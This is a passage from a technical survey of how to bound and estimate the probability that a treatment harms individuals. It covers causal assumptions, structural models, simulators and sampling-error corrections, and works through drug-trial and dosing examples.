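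Many doctors would not recognise the remaining harm as harm. In the population that reaches the upper bound of 0.115, some people recover only if treated. The rest have the same chance of recovery with or without the drug, and they account for all the harm. Among choosers, for example, 30% recover only on the drug, and 70% recover with probability one seventh either way. Watson and Beckers acknowledge that under their models almost every treatment, including safe ones, has a positive P(H). A λ chosen with deterministic models in mind is therefore too strict, and they suggest setting it relative to the P(H) of an ineffective treatment. Their conclusion that treatment is justified at λ = 2 would also hold at a lower λ.

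### The margin condition and soft exogeneity

Watson and Beckers propose two further assumptions, each with a number the researcher must choose. Under the margin condition, each person's chance of choosing the drug, of recovering on it and of recovering without it lies between ε and 1 − ε. (This ε is unrelated to the ε in ε-limited harm.) A deterministic model can satisfy the condition only if ε is zero.

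With ε = 0.05, the Watson–Beckers data give a P(H) between 0.034 and 0.113. Treatment is justified for λ below 2.49, even at the upper bound. The lower bound is above zero because everyone has at least a 5% chance of failing on the drug and at least a 5% chance of recovering without it. Even at that bound, an agent with λ above 8.4 would have to refuse a drug that raises recovery by 28 points and helps both groups on average. Data can rule out values of ε that are too large. Here ε cannot exceed about 0.085, because only 10% of choosers would recover without the drug.

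Soft exogeneity limits confounding by assuming that each person's probability of choosing the drug differs from the population average by at most δ. At δ = 0, the choice is as good as random. If δ is small, choosers and non-choosers are similar mixtures of people, so a large difference between their recovery rates means that people's chances of recovery vary widely within the mixture. In these data, people with better chances on the drug also tend to have better chances without it, which reduces how much harm is possible.

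Confounding in the Watson–Beckers data is so strong that δ must be at least 0.37. The upper bound on P(H) is 0.139 at δ = 0.4 and falls only to 0.135 at the smallest δ consistent with the data. The assumption suits studies in which treatment is nearly random, such as a trial where a few people do not follow their assignment.

Watson and Beckers test the two assumptions by fitting models to real datasets and treating the fitted models as the truth, so that they know the right answers. One dataset covers the education, income and age of 48,842 people. They estimate the effect of a bachelor's degree on earning more than $50,000, then hide age, which affects both education and income. Using the fitted model's margin of 0.122 reduces the width of the range for the probability of benefit from 0.161 to 0.030. The range for P(H) narrows by the same amount, because the two probabilities differ by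 the ATE. The other dataset is JOBS II, a randomised trial of a job-search programme for unemployed people in Michigan, with depression as the outcome. Using the fitted δ of 0.0125 narrows the ranges there by about 40%.

These gains are optimistic because the calculations use the true ε and δ, which a researcher would not know. Watson and Beckers add that the true confounding in the income data surely involves more than age in two categories. They say more detailed causes would push individual chances closer to 0 or 1 and so make the true margin smaller. In 18 simulated populations, the range for the probability of benefit narrowed by 15.5% to 68.4%.

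They also warn that a wrong value of ε or δ can produce bounds that exclude the truth. Their tests only check whether some model with the chosen value could have produced the data, so a wrong value can pass. In the income data, margins up to 0.159 pass, although the true one is 0.122. They recommend using cautious values or reporting the bounds for a range of values.

### Varying the correlation between outcomes

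A sensitivity analysis makes this kind of reporting systematic. The researcher leaves one unknown quantity open and reports how the answer changes with it. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, use the correlation between Y_1 and Y_0, written ρ (rho). With binary outcomes, ρ and the two recovery rates determine every cell of the two-by-two table, and

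P(H) = q(1 − p) − ρ × √[p(1 − p) q(1 − q)].

Counterfactual independence is the case where the correlation ρ between the potential outcomes is 0. For the trial with rates of 49% and 21%, the probability of harm is 0.107 − 0.204ρ. Because no cell of the joint distribution can be negative, ρ must lie between −0.51 and 0.53. These two values give the trial bounds of 0.21 and 0, respectively.

The formula lets a doctor ask whether the correlation ρ is high enough to justify treating everyone. Treating everyone is right if ρ is above −0.16 when λ = 2, above 0.07 when λ = 3, and above 0.39 when λ = 10. A doctor who cannot say how many patients the drug harms may still be confident that the correlation is not strongly negative.

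Wu and colleagues think that experienced practitioners can often give a rough range for ρ, or at least its sign. They regard a positive correlation as a mild assumption in medicine because a patient's general health affects both outcomes. Under this assumption, q(1 − p) is an upper bound on P(H), here 0.107 for the population, or 0.084 if the correlation is positive among choosers and among non-choosers. Trial data cannot test the assumption, and it can be false. In Mueller and Pearl's example, no man would survive both with the drug and without it, so ρ is −0.51, the lowest possible value. The argument from general health is also weaker within groups of patients whose health is similar.

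An upper limit on ρ produces a lower limit on harm, even when the drug helps on average. Wu and colleagues discuss Xigris, a drug for severe sepsis. In a trial of 1,690 patients, it reduced deaths within 28 days from 31% to 25%, and American regulators approved it in 2001 despite a rise in serious bleeding. With these rates, a correlation of 0.5 would mean that the drug killed 7% of patients and saved 13%. P(H) is zero only if the correlation is 0.86. The case shows that a drug with a modest average benefit could still harm a substantial share of patients, but it does not confirm that Xigris did so. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2011 because it had failed to show a survival benefit.

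They also apply the method to 5,735 intensive-care patients, 38% of whom had a catheter inserted into the pulmonary artery. They adjust for 72 recorded characteristics and assume that these capture all confounding. The procedure lowers 30-day survival by 5.5 percentage points on average, and P(H) is between 0.074 and 0.290. Assuming a positive correlation reduces the upper bound to 0.207. The narrower range doesn't change any decision, because even an agent with λ = 0 would avoid a procedure that lowers survival.

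### An exact value without monotonicity

Some researchers seek conditions under which data determine P(H) exactly. Shingaki and Kuroki (2021), in *Identification and Estimation of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes in Observational Studies*, use a covariate with at least four values, such as a blood marker sorted into four levels. They assume that each of the four types of people has its own probability of choosing the drug, and that the mix of types varies with the marker. The recovery rates at each level under each action, combined with observational data on who chose the drug and who recovered, give enough equations to solve for the share of each type.

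The equations have a unique solution only if all four types exist, so the method presupposes that the drug harms somebody. It also requires the types to differ in how often they choose the drug, and the marker to be unrelated to that choice among people of the same type. The last condition is implausible for age, which doctors consider when they prescribe. It is plausible for a marker that neither the doctor nor the patient has seen, but it can still fail, because two people who would both recover only on the drug may differ in general health, which may affect both the marker and the choice. If the equations have no solution, at least one condition is false, but a solution does not prove that all of them are true.

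With two such covariates, Shingaki and Kuroki do not need the recovery rates from a trial. *Identification and Estimation of "Probabilities of Causation" in the Presence of Confounding* (2026) extends this line of work to studies whose participants are not representative of the population.

Several trials can take the place of the covariate. *The Promises of Multiple Experiments* (2025) assumes that the relation between a person's results with and without treatment is the same in every trial. In the simplest case, the people who would recover without the drug have the same chance of recovering on it in each trial, and so do the people who would not. Call these two chances s and t. Each trial then gives one equation,

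p = s × q + t × (1 − q),

and two trials with different values of q determine both. Suppose a second trial, in healthier patients, finds recovery rates of 65% with the drug and 61% without it. Together with the 49% and 21% trial, this gives s = 0.806 and t = 0.406. In the first trial P(H) is then 0.21 × (1 − 0.806) = 0.041. A solution outside the range from 0 to 1 would refute the assumption, as would a third trial that did not fit the same equation. But the patients in the second trial are healthier, and the drug may well work differently in them.

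### One dataset under each assumption

The table applies the assumptions to the Watson–Beckers data, where the ATE is 0.28. The last column gives the harm aversion below which treating everyone is sure to be better than treating nobody.

| Data and assumption | P(H) | Treat if λ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Trial alone, no assumption | 0–0.21 | 1.33 |
| Trial alone, stochastic monotonicity | 0–0.149 | 1.88 |
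| Trial and survey, no assumption | 0–0.16 | 1.75 |
| Trial and survey, soft exogeneity with δ = 0.4 | 0–0.139 | 2.02 |
| Trial and survey, stochastic monotonicity | 0–0.115 | 2.44 |
| Trial and survey, margin condition with ε = 0.05 | 0.034–0.113 | 2.49 |
| Positive correlation in the population | 0–0.107 | 2.61 |
| Independence in the population | 0.107 | 2.61 |
| Positive correlation among choosers and among non-choosers | 0–0.084 | 3.33 |
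| Independence among choosers and among non-choosers | 0.084 | 3.33 |
| Monotonicity | 0 | any value |

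## Computing harm from a fully specified causal model

Each assumption above restricts the joint distribution of one person's outcomes under two actions. A fully specified structural causal model determines that distribution, so an agent that has one can calculate a single value for harm instead of a range. The accuracy of that value depends on the model's assumptions about the noise, and trial data can't test all of them.

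### Inferring the noise, changing the action, recomputing

Pearl calls the three steps of a counterfactual calculation abduction, action and prediction. An example from Richens and colleagues can be worked by hand. Alice invests $80 in the stock market and expects to get back a normally distributed amount with a mean and standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her stake by any factor up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80.

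Suppose the assistant doubles the stake and Alice ends up $60 in debt. Abduction means working out from this result that the market turns her original stake into a debt of $30. Action means setting the multiplier back to 1, the default. Prediction means recomputing the result with the same market, which gives a debt of $30. The assistant has therefore harmed Alice by $30. Often several noise values fit what happened. Abduction then gives a probability for each, and prediction averages the results using those probabilities.

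The assistant calculates expected harm by averaging over the possible market outcomes. Each extra multiple of the stake raises Alice's expected return by $100 and her expected harm by $8.33. A harm-averse assistant therefore multiplies the stake by 20 if its harm-aversion coefficient λ is below about 12, and otherwise makes the trade that adds $10. A risk-averse assistant never makes the $10 trade. If its aversion is strong enough, it cancels the investment, because cancelling removes the variance and adding $10 does not.

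All this assumes that the market result is the same whatever the assistant does, which is a safe assumption for a small investor. If the model instead drew a new market result for each action, the trade that adds $10 for certain would have an expected harm of about $52.

### A dose-response model for aripiprazole

Richens and colleagues apply the same method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Their model comes from Crippa and Orsini (2016), in *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means*, who pooled five randomised trials with nearly 1,600 schizoaffective patients. The trials compared doses of 2 to 30 mg a day with a placebo. They measured the change in symptoms on a scale of 30 items, each scored from 1 to 7. The pooled model is

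y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε₀,

where a is the daily dose, y is the improvement in points and ε₀ is the residual, the part of a patient's improvement that the dose does not explain. The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. Between 10 and 30 mg it equals [a³ − 1.5(a − 10)³] / 900. With the estimates θ₁ = 0.937 and θ₂ = −1.156, the average improvement over placebo peaks at 10.4 points at 19.3 mg and then declines slightly.

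Richens and colleagues take the improvement as the utility and a dose of zero as the default. They treat θ₁ and θ₂ as random, with variances of 0.03 and 0.10, and combine the two sources of variation into one noise term ε with a standard normal distribution:

y = μ(a) + g(a)ε + ε₀, with g(a) = √(0.03a² + 0.10f(a)²).

Here μ(a) is the average improvement at dose a. Since μ and g are both zero at a dose of zero, a patient's gain over placebo is μ(a) + g(a)ε. The drug harms the patients for whom this is negative. Averaging their losses gives a closed form,

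expected harm = g(a)φ(z) − μ(a)[1 − Φ(z)], with z = μ(a)/g(a),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the area to its left. Richens and colleagues prove a more general version for any normally distributed outcome whose mean and spread depend on the action.

At 19.3 mg, μ is 10.4 and g is 3.95, so z is 2.63. The drug then harms 0.4% of patients, and expected harm is about 0.005 points.

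An agent with λ = 0 chooses 19.3 mg, and one with λ = 100 chooses 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues also find that a lower dose can cut harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the effect. With their parameters, that dose is about 16.3 mg. The trade looks favourable because the average curve is nearly flat around its peak, while g keeps growing with the dose. They conclude that maximising expected utility without regard to harm will often lead to extreme harm. But the 90% cut is from 0.005 points to 0.0005 on a 180-point scale. A lower dose can also be justified without a harm calculation. Crippa and Orsini had already estimated that 10.4 mg gives 80% of the maximum effect, and suggested that this might help avoid side effects.

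### The residual that cancels

The closed form does not contain the residual ε₀. The model gives each patient the same residual at every dose, so it cancels when we subtract the outcome on placebo from the outcome on the drug. Richens and colleagues point out this cancellation, which lets them compute harm without knowing how large the residual is.

But each patient in the trials was assigned to only one dose, so the data can't show whether a patient who did 8 points worse than average on 19.3 mg would also have done 8 points worse than average on placebo. The cancellation is an assumption about how a person's outcomes on different doses are related, like the assumptions in the binary case.

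Suppose, for illustration, that the residual has a standard deviation of 10 points, which is modest given that the standard deviations in the trial arms run from 18 to 29. If a patient's residual is drawn afresh for each dose rather than shared across doses, the standard deviation of the gain over placebo rises from 3.95 to √(3.95² + 10² + 10²) = 14.7 points. Expected harm at 19.3 mg rises about 400-fold, from 0.005 points to about 2. The distribution of outcomes at every dose is unchanged, so the two models fit the trials equally well.

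Consider a patient who took 19.3 mg and improved by 2 points, 8.4 fewer than average. If the residual is shared, abduction attributes about 7.3 of the missing points to it. The patient would then have worsened by about 7 points on placebo, and the chance that the drug did harm is below 1%. If the residual is drawn afresh, the patient's result gives no information about the placebo outcome, and there is a 42% chance that they would have improved by more than 2 points without the drug.

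Intermediate cases are also possible. In the table, the correlation between a patient's residuals on placebo and on the drug varies, while the standard deviation stays at the illustrative value of 10.

| Correlation of residuals | Patients worse off than on placebo | Expected harm (points) | Giving 19.3 mg beats placebo if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Richens and colleagues) | 0.4% | 0.005 | about 2,000 |
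| 0.9 | 4% | 0.10 | about 105 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 0.95 | 11 |
| 0 (drawn afresh) | 24% | 2.1 | 5 |
| −1 | 31% | 4.0 | 2.6 |

An agent with λ = 100 should prescribe the drug only if the correlation is roughly 0.9 or more. If the correlation is zero, it should not prescribe the drug at any dose, because no dose raises the limit on λ much above 5.

The correlation between a patient's residuals on the drug and on placebo is probably neither 1 nor 0. Part of the residual reflects the course of the illness, which would probably have been similar on either treatment. Part is rating error, which would differ between doses. Drawing this error afresh for each dose overstates the harm, because a lower rating alone does not make a patient worse off. A third part may be personal reactions to the drug, which have no counterpart on placebo. A shared residual leaves out these reactions, which a harm-averse doctor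 worries about most.

The remaining spread in the model comes from the figures of 0.03 and 0.10. In Crippa and Orsini's analysis, these are the variances of the pooled estimates, so they describe uncertainty about the average curve rather than how much patients differ in their response. The two estimates also have a covariance of −0.05, which Richens and colleagues set to zero for simplicity. Including the covariance makes the uncertainty about the average effect at 19.3 mg much smaller, and the formula then gives an expected harm of less than a billionth of a point.

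The published 0.005 is therefore better read as an overstated chance that the drug is worse than placebo on average, not as an estimate of how many patients it hurts. The example shows how to do the calculation, but its numbers should not guide dosing. Estimating the harm would take evidence on how individual patients' responses vary, which published averages for each trial arm do not contain.

### Learned models with the same fit

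The dose-response equation is short, so its assumption about noise is easy to find. The assumption is harder to find in a deep structural causal model, which uses neural networks to learn each variable's function from data. Richens and colleagues think such models could extend harm estimates to complex settings. In one of their examples, a model takes a brain scan from a patient with multiple sclerosis and generates the scan the patient would have had without the disease. Another model could then convert the difference between the two scans into lost years of healthy life.

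Training makes such a model reproduce the observed data, but many models can do that equally well. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) gives an example of two models, each with one noise variable U that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The outcome with treatment is U in both, and the outcome without treatment is U − 1 in one and −U in the other. In both models, treated outcomes are uniform between 0 and 1 and untreated outcomes are uniform between −1 and 0, so no amount of data on treatments and outcomes can distinguish the models. For an untreated person with an outcome of −0.9, one model predicts 0.1 with treatment and the other predicts 0.9.

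Suppose the treatment also has a side effect that reduces everyone's gain by 0.5. In the model with U − 1, everyone still gains 0.5 overall. In the model with −U, the net gain is 2U − 0.5, so the treatment harms a quarter of people.

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that the ambiguity disappears if there is a single noise variable, independent of the treatment, and the outcome always rises with it. (In their example, this rules out the model with −U.) Under this condition, people keep the same rank in the outcome distribution under either treatment, and this way of pairing outcomes gives the least expected harm. A model built this way therefore always gives the lower bound on expected harm, given whatever characteristics it takes into account, which is awkward for a harm-averse agent.

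With two or more noise variables, the guarantee fails. If the noise is normally distributed, rotating it for some treatments but not others changes the counterfactuals without changing the predictions, because rotation leaves the noise distribution the same. *Deep Counterfactual Estimation with Categorical Background Variables* (2022) addresses the same problem with a different assumption, that part of the hidden noise is categorical.

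De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, extend the idea of preserving ranks to outcomes with many dimensions, such as images. They prove that, under certain conditions, one such mapping between noise and outcome is unique. In a test with known answers, their method's average error was 0.76%, compared with 607% for an earlier method in the same setting. They warn that many published models have no such guarantee and so can't support causal claims. Researchers often check these models by testing whether a change to the input shows up in the generated image, or whether undoing the change restores the original. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues use the same checks on chest X-rays but say that good scores do not establish causal validity. Their own guarantee picks out a single answer but doesn't show that real patients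 keep their ranks.

A more practical check, used by Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, is to train a second model that fits the data as well as the first but whose counterfactuals differ as much as possible. In a case where theory guarantees a unique answer, the second model's fit worsened as soon as its counterfactuals began to differ. In a case with two-dimensional noise, they could differ by about as much as a typical intervention changes the outcome before the fit worsened. An analyst could instead train the second model to maximise expected harm while still fitting the data. The result would show that harm could be at least that high, but it would not be a safe upper bound because the search may miss the worst case.

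### Simulators and patient world models

In a simulator the programmer controls the noise, so one can run the same simulated person under both actions and compare the results. This is why Richens and colleagues mention simulations as an exception to the usual difficulty. Programmers usually start both runs from the same random seed, which produces the same sequence of random numbers but does not ensure that each event gets the same number in both runs. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates the problem with a vaccine that has no effect. The vaccinated run draws one extra random number per recipient to check whether the vaccine worked, so every later event gets a different number than in the other run. Some simulated people then fall ill in only one run, and the useless vaccine appears to harm some of them and help others. Average infection rates are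 still valid.

Buffalo and colleagues fix this by tying each random number to a particular event, such as one person's contact with another on a given day. An infection occurs if the event's number is below the infection risk. If a vaccine lowers that risk from 30% to 10%, a number below 0.1 means infection with or without the vaccine, one between 0.1 and 0.3 means infection only without it, and a higher number means no infection. The vaccine therefore never causes an infection at that contact. If the simulator drew separate numbers for the two runs, the infection rates would be the same, but 7% of contacts would cause an infection only with the vaccine. The fix makes the program match its designer's causal model, but the absence of harm at each contact comes from the rule about the shared number and is not a finding about vaccines.

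The same gap affects patient world models, which simulate how a patient's health develops under different treatments. Researchers often validate these models by checking that they reproduce transition rates and outcome rates. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (Qi and Xiong, October 2026) examines what these checks leave undetermined. In its set-up, an initial treatment, A or B, leads to an intermediate state of health. All patients then receive the same further care, and an adverse outcome either occurs or does not. Harm is P(H) for treatment A, with B as the default.

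Suppose there are three intermediate states, equally likely under either treatment, and half the patients in each state go on to have the adverse outcome. Models that match these frequencies can give different values for harm. In one such model, each patient's outcome is the same in all three states, so the choice of treatment makes no difference and harm is 0. In another, no patient reaches the same state under A as under B, and no patient has the same outcome in all three states, so harm is 1/3.

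The outcome rates alone allow harm of up to 1/2. The limit of 1/3 comes from assuming that the outcome depends on the treatment only through the intermediate state and that the noise in the two stages is independent. With three states and two possible outcomes, at least two states must give a patient the same outcome, so the treatments can't lead to different outcomes for everyone.

Qi and Xiong then relax both assumptions gradually, using two numbers. The first caps how much the two stages may depend on each other, and the second caps how often a patient's outcome in a given state may differ according to the treatment that led there. In the example, the upper limit rises by half the sum of the two numbers, so setting both to 0.05 raises it from 0.333 to 0.383. When the sum reaches 1/3, the upper limit is back at 1/2 and the causal structure no longer lowers it. As with most of the assumptions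 above, observational data do not generally determine these numbers.

Qi and Xiong also audited two public simulators. In EpiCare, a benchmark for treatment decisions over several visits, they ran 120 configurations with about a million simulated patients each and found almost no dependence between the stages. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, the actions they compared led to separate sets of intermediate states, so requiring one consistent response mechanism did not narrow the range more than comparing states in pairs does. They report both as negative results. The audits measured dependence only in the simulators, so they don't establish how much harm the treatments would do to real patients.

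### When to rely on a full model

A fully specified model is well justified when its noise represents something identifiable that the action can't affect, such as the stock market in Alice's case or perhaps the weather in a model of crop treatments. It is also reasonable for machines and software, because their builders know how they work. It is much harder to justify when the noise represents all of a patient's unmeasured characteristics. Repeated measurements of the same patients can help by showing how much of the residual is stable and how much changes from week to week, but they don't fully determine how outcomes with and without treatment are paired.

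Researchers who report harm from a full model should therefore say how the noise carries over from one action to the other, and give the harm under other pairings that fit the data equally well, as in the table for aripiprazole. This takes little extra work, because the fitted outcome distributions stay the same and only the correlation changes. Researchers can test the simulators by adding an inert treatment and checking that every simulated person's outcome stays the same. If any outcome changes, the random numbers are misaligned, but passing the test doesn't prove that they are aligned.

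Qi and Xiong propose a fuller procedure for patient world models. Researchers first state what information they rely on, then calculate the range of harm and show how it changes as they relax the causal assumptions. They say whether each range is sharp or only conservative, compare it with the range from outcome rates alone, and also publish null results. The comparison with outcome rates matters most for a harm-averse agent because it shows how much of an action's apparent safety comes from the model's assumptions.

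## Allowing for sampling error in the bounds

Almost every range so far treats the recovery rates as known, but a real trial only estimates them. The obvious method, called plug-in estimation, is to put the estimates into the formulas as if they were the true rates. This makes the range of possible harm look narrower than it is and puts the upper bound too low, which is the dangerous error for a harm-averse agent.

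### Why the estimated range is too narrow

Consider a group in which p and q are both 0.5, so that P(H) can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Suppose a trial has ten people from this group in each arm, and five of the treated recover. If four of the untreated recover, the estimated upper bound is min(0.4, 0.5) = 0.4. If six recover, it is min(0.6, 0.5) = 0.5. Errors downwards lower the estimate but errors upwards leave it unchanged, so the estimate is too low on average. The lower bound is a maximum, so its estimate is too high on average. Over all possible results of this small trial, the estimated range averages about 0.09 to 0.41, which is about a third narrower than the true one.

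The bias is large only when the gap between the two terms in the minimum is small relative to their sampling error. With 1,000 people in each arm, the estimated range in this group would average 0.009 to 0.491. In the trial with recovery rates of 49% and 21%, the terms are 0.21 and 0.51, so there is no noticeable bias with 1,000 people per arm.

Sampling error in small groups can change a decision. Suppose that p is 0.65 and q is 0.35 in a group. The ATE is 0.3 and the upper bound on harm is 0.35, so an agent with λ = 1 can't be sure that treatment is justified. With ten people per arm, the estimated upper bound averages 0.27, and the agent would typically conclude that treatment is justified.

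Averaging over many small groups removes most of the random variation but none of the bias. If a trial contains 100 groups like the one with p = q = 0.5, each with ten people per arm, the estimated upper bound is about 0.41 with a standard error of 0.013, while the true bound is 0.5. Analysts therefore face a trade-off, because finer groups narrow the true range but also make the estimated range too narrow.

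Liang and Wu prove that the estimated range is, on average, no wider than the true range for the same groups, and that the possible error grows with the number of groups, so it matters that four groups are enough. They simulated a population where treatment harms 19.7% of people and predicted each patient's recovery rates from similar patients. When they calculated the range directly from the predictions, it averaged 3.0% to 12.4% and included the true rate in 0.1% of runs. When they used the predictions only to sort patients into groups, then counted recoveries among patients not used to make the predictions, the range averaged 7.3% to 20.4% and included the true rate in 62% of runs. The true rate was very close to the upper bound, so the remaining failures are ordinary sampling error.

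Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009), in *Intersection Bounds*, describe the same bias for any bound that is the largest or smallest of several estimates, and note that in general no estimator removes it completely. To correct an upper bound, they add a margin to each term in proportion to its standard error before taking the minimum, so that an imprecise term is less likely to be the smallest by chance. They can set the margins so that, in large samples, the estimated upper bound is at least as high as the true one at least half the time. The usual standard error also needs correcting because, as *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) points out, it reflects only the uncertainty in the selected term.

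### Kallus's estimator

Kallus separates choosing the smaller term from estimating its value. For the upper bound on harm, his method has four steps.

1. Split the sample into equal parts (he uses five) and set one aside. Use the others to predict, from a person's characteristics x, the recovery rates p̂ and q̂, the probability e of receiving the treatment, and whether p(x) + q(x) is above 1.
2. For each person in the part set aside, use the prediction to choose a term: q(x) if the sum is below 1, and 1 − p(x) if it is above.
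3. Calculate a score that corrects the predicted rate with the person's actual outcome Y. With A = 1 for treated people and 0 for untreated people, the score is q̂ + (1 − A)(Y − q̂)/(1 − e) if the chosen term is q(x), and 1 − p̂ − A(Y − p̂)/e if it is 1 − p(x).
4. Repeat this for every part and average all the scores. Their standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size is the standard error.

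The correction in step 3 makes up for bad predictions. Suppose that half of all patients are treated and the model predicts q̂ = 0.3 for a group whose true rate is 0.4. Treated patients score 0.3. Untreated patients score 1.7 if they recover and −0.3 if they don't, so their average score at the true rate is 0.5. The overall average is 0.4, which is the true rate.

Setting part of the data aside, which statisticians call cross-fitting, deals with the bias from taking the minimum. In the group with p = q = 0.5, chance may still determine which term the method chooses, but the method then estimates that term from new patients, so the estimate averages 0.5. If the method chooses the wrong term in a group where the two differ, it uses the larger one and the upper bound comes out too high, which is safer than too low. These mistakes are most likely where the two terms are nearly equal, and there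 they raise the bound only slightly.

Kallus proves several guarantees for large samples. They assume that the data have no unrecorded confounding, as in a trial.

| Quality of the predictions | What the method gives |
|---|---|
| All predictions approach the truth, even fairly slowly | The sharp bounds, with accurate confidence intervals |
| Either the recovery rates or the treatment probabilities are wrong | Estimates that still approach the sharp bounds |
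| The choice of term is wrong as well | Estimates that approach valid but looser bounds |
| Both the recovery rates and the treatment probabilities are wrong | No guarantee |

In a randomised trial the researchers set the treatment probability, so the case in the last row can't occur. The bounds are valid even if every other prediction is wrong.

Kallus relied on this in his study of French job counselling. Because the experiment was randomised, he used simple linear regressions without worrying about whether they were correct, since errors could only loosen the bounds. That makes his finding of harm more credible. He also compared the method with the plug-in estimate on simulated data, using random forests and 100 datasets at each sample size. He never specifies how each simulated person's two outcomes are paired, so there is no true harm rate, and he instead tests whether the confidence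 intervals contain the true bounds. He reports the results only as graphs.

His estimator handles binary outcomes. Ji, Lei and Spector (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects*, extend the idea to outcomes of any kind. For an upper bound on harm, their method assigns a score to each possible outcome under the action and to each possible outcome under the default, chosen so that the two scores for any pair add up to at least the loss. The average of the summed scores is then at least the expected harm, however the outcomes are paired. A trial can estimate this average because each score depends on only one outcome.

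In the earlier example with death, disability and full recovery, we can assign a score of ½ to death on the drug, ½ to full recovery without it, and 0 to every other outcome. Someone who dies on the drug but would have recovered fully without it has a loss of 1 and a total score of 1. For every smaller loss, the total score is also at least as large as the loss. Since 30% die on the drug and 30% recover fully without it, the bound is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3, the same maximum as before.

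Ji and colleagues use one part of the data to find good scores and another to average them. In a randomised trial, even if the fitted model is poor, their upper bound is never too low on average and its confidence limits are valid in large samples. By contrast, Kallus's theorems guarantee accurate intervals only when the predictions approach the truth. Ji and colleagues also let the analyst try several models or sets of covariates and keep the one with the tightest limit, after adjusting for the search.

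### A one-sided limit on harm

An estimate that is right on average is still too low about half the time. If the estimated upper bound on harm is too low, a harm-averse agent may treat when it should not, whereas if it is too high, the agent only gives up some benefit. The agent therefore needs a value that is below the true upper bound in, say, no more than 5% of samples. The one-sided 95% confidence limit, the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, is such a value.

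For the trial with recovery rates of 49% and 21% and 1,000 people in each arm, the upper bound on harm is q = 0.21. Its standard error is √(0.21 × 0.79 / 1,000) = 0.013, so the upper confidence limit is 0.21 + 1.645 × 0.013 = 0.23. A two-sided interval would run from 0.185 to 0.235, but it would give equal weight to overestimates of the upper bound, which matter less to this agent. The upper bound is the smaller of two terms, and when either could be the smaller, the multiplier should rise from 1.645 to about 1.95 because there are two chances of a low estimate.

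The ATE is also an estimate. In this trial the agent should treat if p − (1 + λ)q is positive, so it needs a one-sided limit on the whole expression. Replacing only 0.21 with its limit lowers the highest λ that justifies treatment from 1.33 to 1.21. Allowing for the error in both rates together lowers it to about 1.09.

In *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability*, Ek and Zachariah (2025) use one-sided confidence limits to decide whom to treat. They learn a set of candidate rules from one part of the data and use the other part to calculate an upper confidence limit on each rule's risk. They then pick the rule with the fewest bad outcomes overall among those whose limits are low enough. Splitting the data matters because an agent that searches many groups will find some that look safe by luck.

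Their measure of risk is the share of treated patients who have a bad outcome, whether or not they would have done better untreated. This share is an upper bound on counterfactual harm, because it includes every patient whom the treatment harms.

### How many people a study needs

Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, calculate how large a trial and an observational study must be to estimate the Tian–Pearl bounds with a given precision. They work with the probability of benefit, but the bounds on harm have the same form. If one of the sums in the upper bound is clearly the smallest, the estimated upper bound is approximately normal, with the same standard error as the estimate of that sum.

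If two sums tie, this no longer holds, and the standard bootstrap, which re-estimates the bound on samples redrawn from the data, also fails. Cheng and colleagues instead add small random errors to the estimated rates many times and record how much the bound moves.

For planning, they take the sum with the most estimated parts. In the case of harm this is q − p + a₁ + d₀, where a₁ and d₀ come from the observational study. With m people in a trial with equal arms and n in the observational study, the 95% margin of error is at most

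1.96 × √(1/m + 1/(4n)).

A margin of error of 0.05 requires 1,921 people in each study. Li, Mao and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation: Adequate Size of Experimental and Observational Samples*, recommended 6,147 in each because they added up the margins of the separate rates. Adding them treats every error as if it were at its worst in the same direction, whereas independent errors partly cancel.

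The formula above requires at least 1,537 people in the trial, however large the observational study is, and at least 385 in the observational study, however large the trial is. Cheng and colleagues also print a version for studies of unequal size, but it inverts the ratio of the two sizes. The error has no effect when the sizes are equal, but when the trial is ten times as large as the observational study, their version gives a trial size of about 1,575 instead of about 5,380.

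Their simulations give little reason to plan for fewer than 1,921 people in each study. The average error fell below 0.05 with fewer than 300 people in each, which they take as a sign that 1,921 is more than enough. But keeping the error below 0.05 in 95% of samples is a stricter target than an average error of 0.05. For normally distributed errors, it takes about six times as many people, and a sixth of 1,921 is 320, which is close to the simulated result.

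Combining studies adds sampling error because the narrower bound depends on more estimated rates. In the Watson–Beckers data, the survey lowers the upper bound on harm from 0.21 to 0.16. The one-sided 95% limits depend on the size of the studies:

| People per trial arm | People in the survey | Limit from the trial alone | Limit from both studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0.277 | 0.281 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.231 | 0.198 |
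| 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.217 | 0.172 |

With 100 people per arm, the survey's extra sampling error cancels its whole advantage. These limits allow only for sampling error, and a survey of a different population would add a bias that increasing the sample size would not remove.

Sampling error also affects cases where two studies seem to determine P(H) exactly. For the men in Mueller and Pearl's drug trial, the lower and upper bounds are both 0.21. If researchers repeated both studies with new men from the same population, the estimated lower bound would exceed the estimated upper bound about half the time. With studies of that size, an excess of up to about 0.04 would not be evidence that the two studies' populations differ.

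A margin of 0.05 may be too wide for a strongly harm-averse agent. At λ = 10, the trial with rates of 49% and 21% would justify treatment only if P(H) were below 0.028. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes 25 times as many people, or about 48,000 in each study. An agent that wants this precision for separate groups of patients needs that many people from every group in each study.

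## Deciding when the bounds are wide

A larger study reduces sampling error but leaves the range of possible harm as wide as before. A doctor faced with a wide range still has to decide whether to treat, because leaving a patient untreated is also a decision. The recovery rates below are exact except where sampling error is mentioned.

### Three cases

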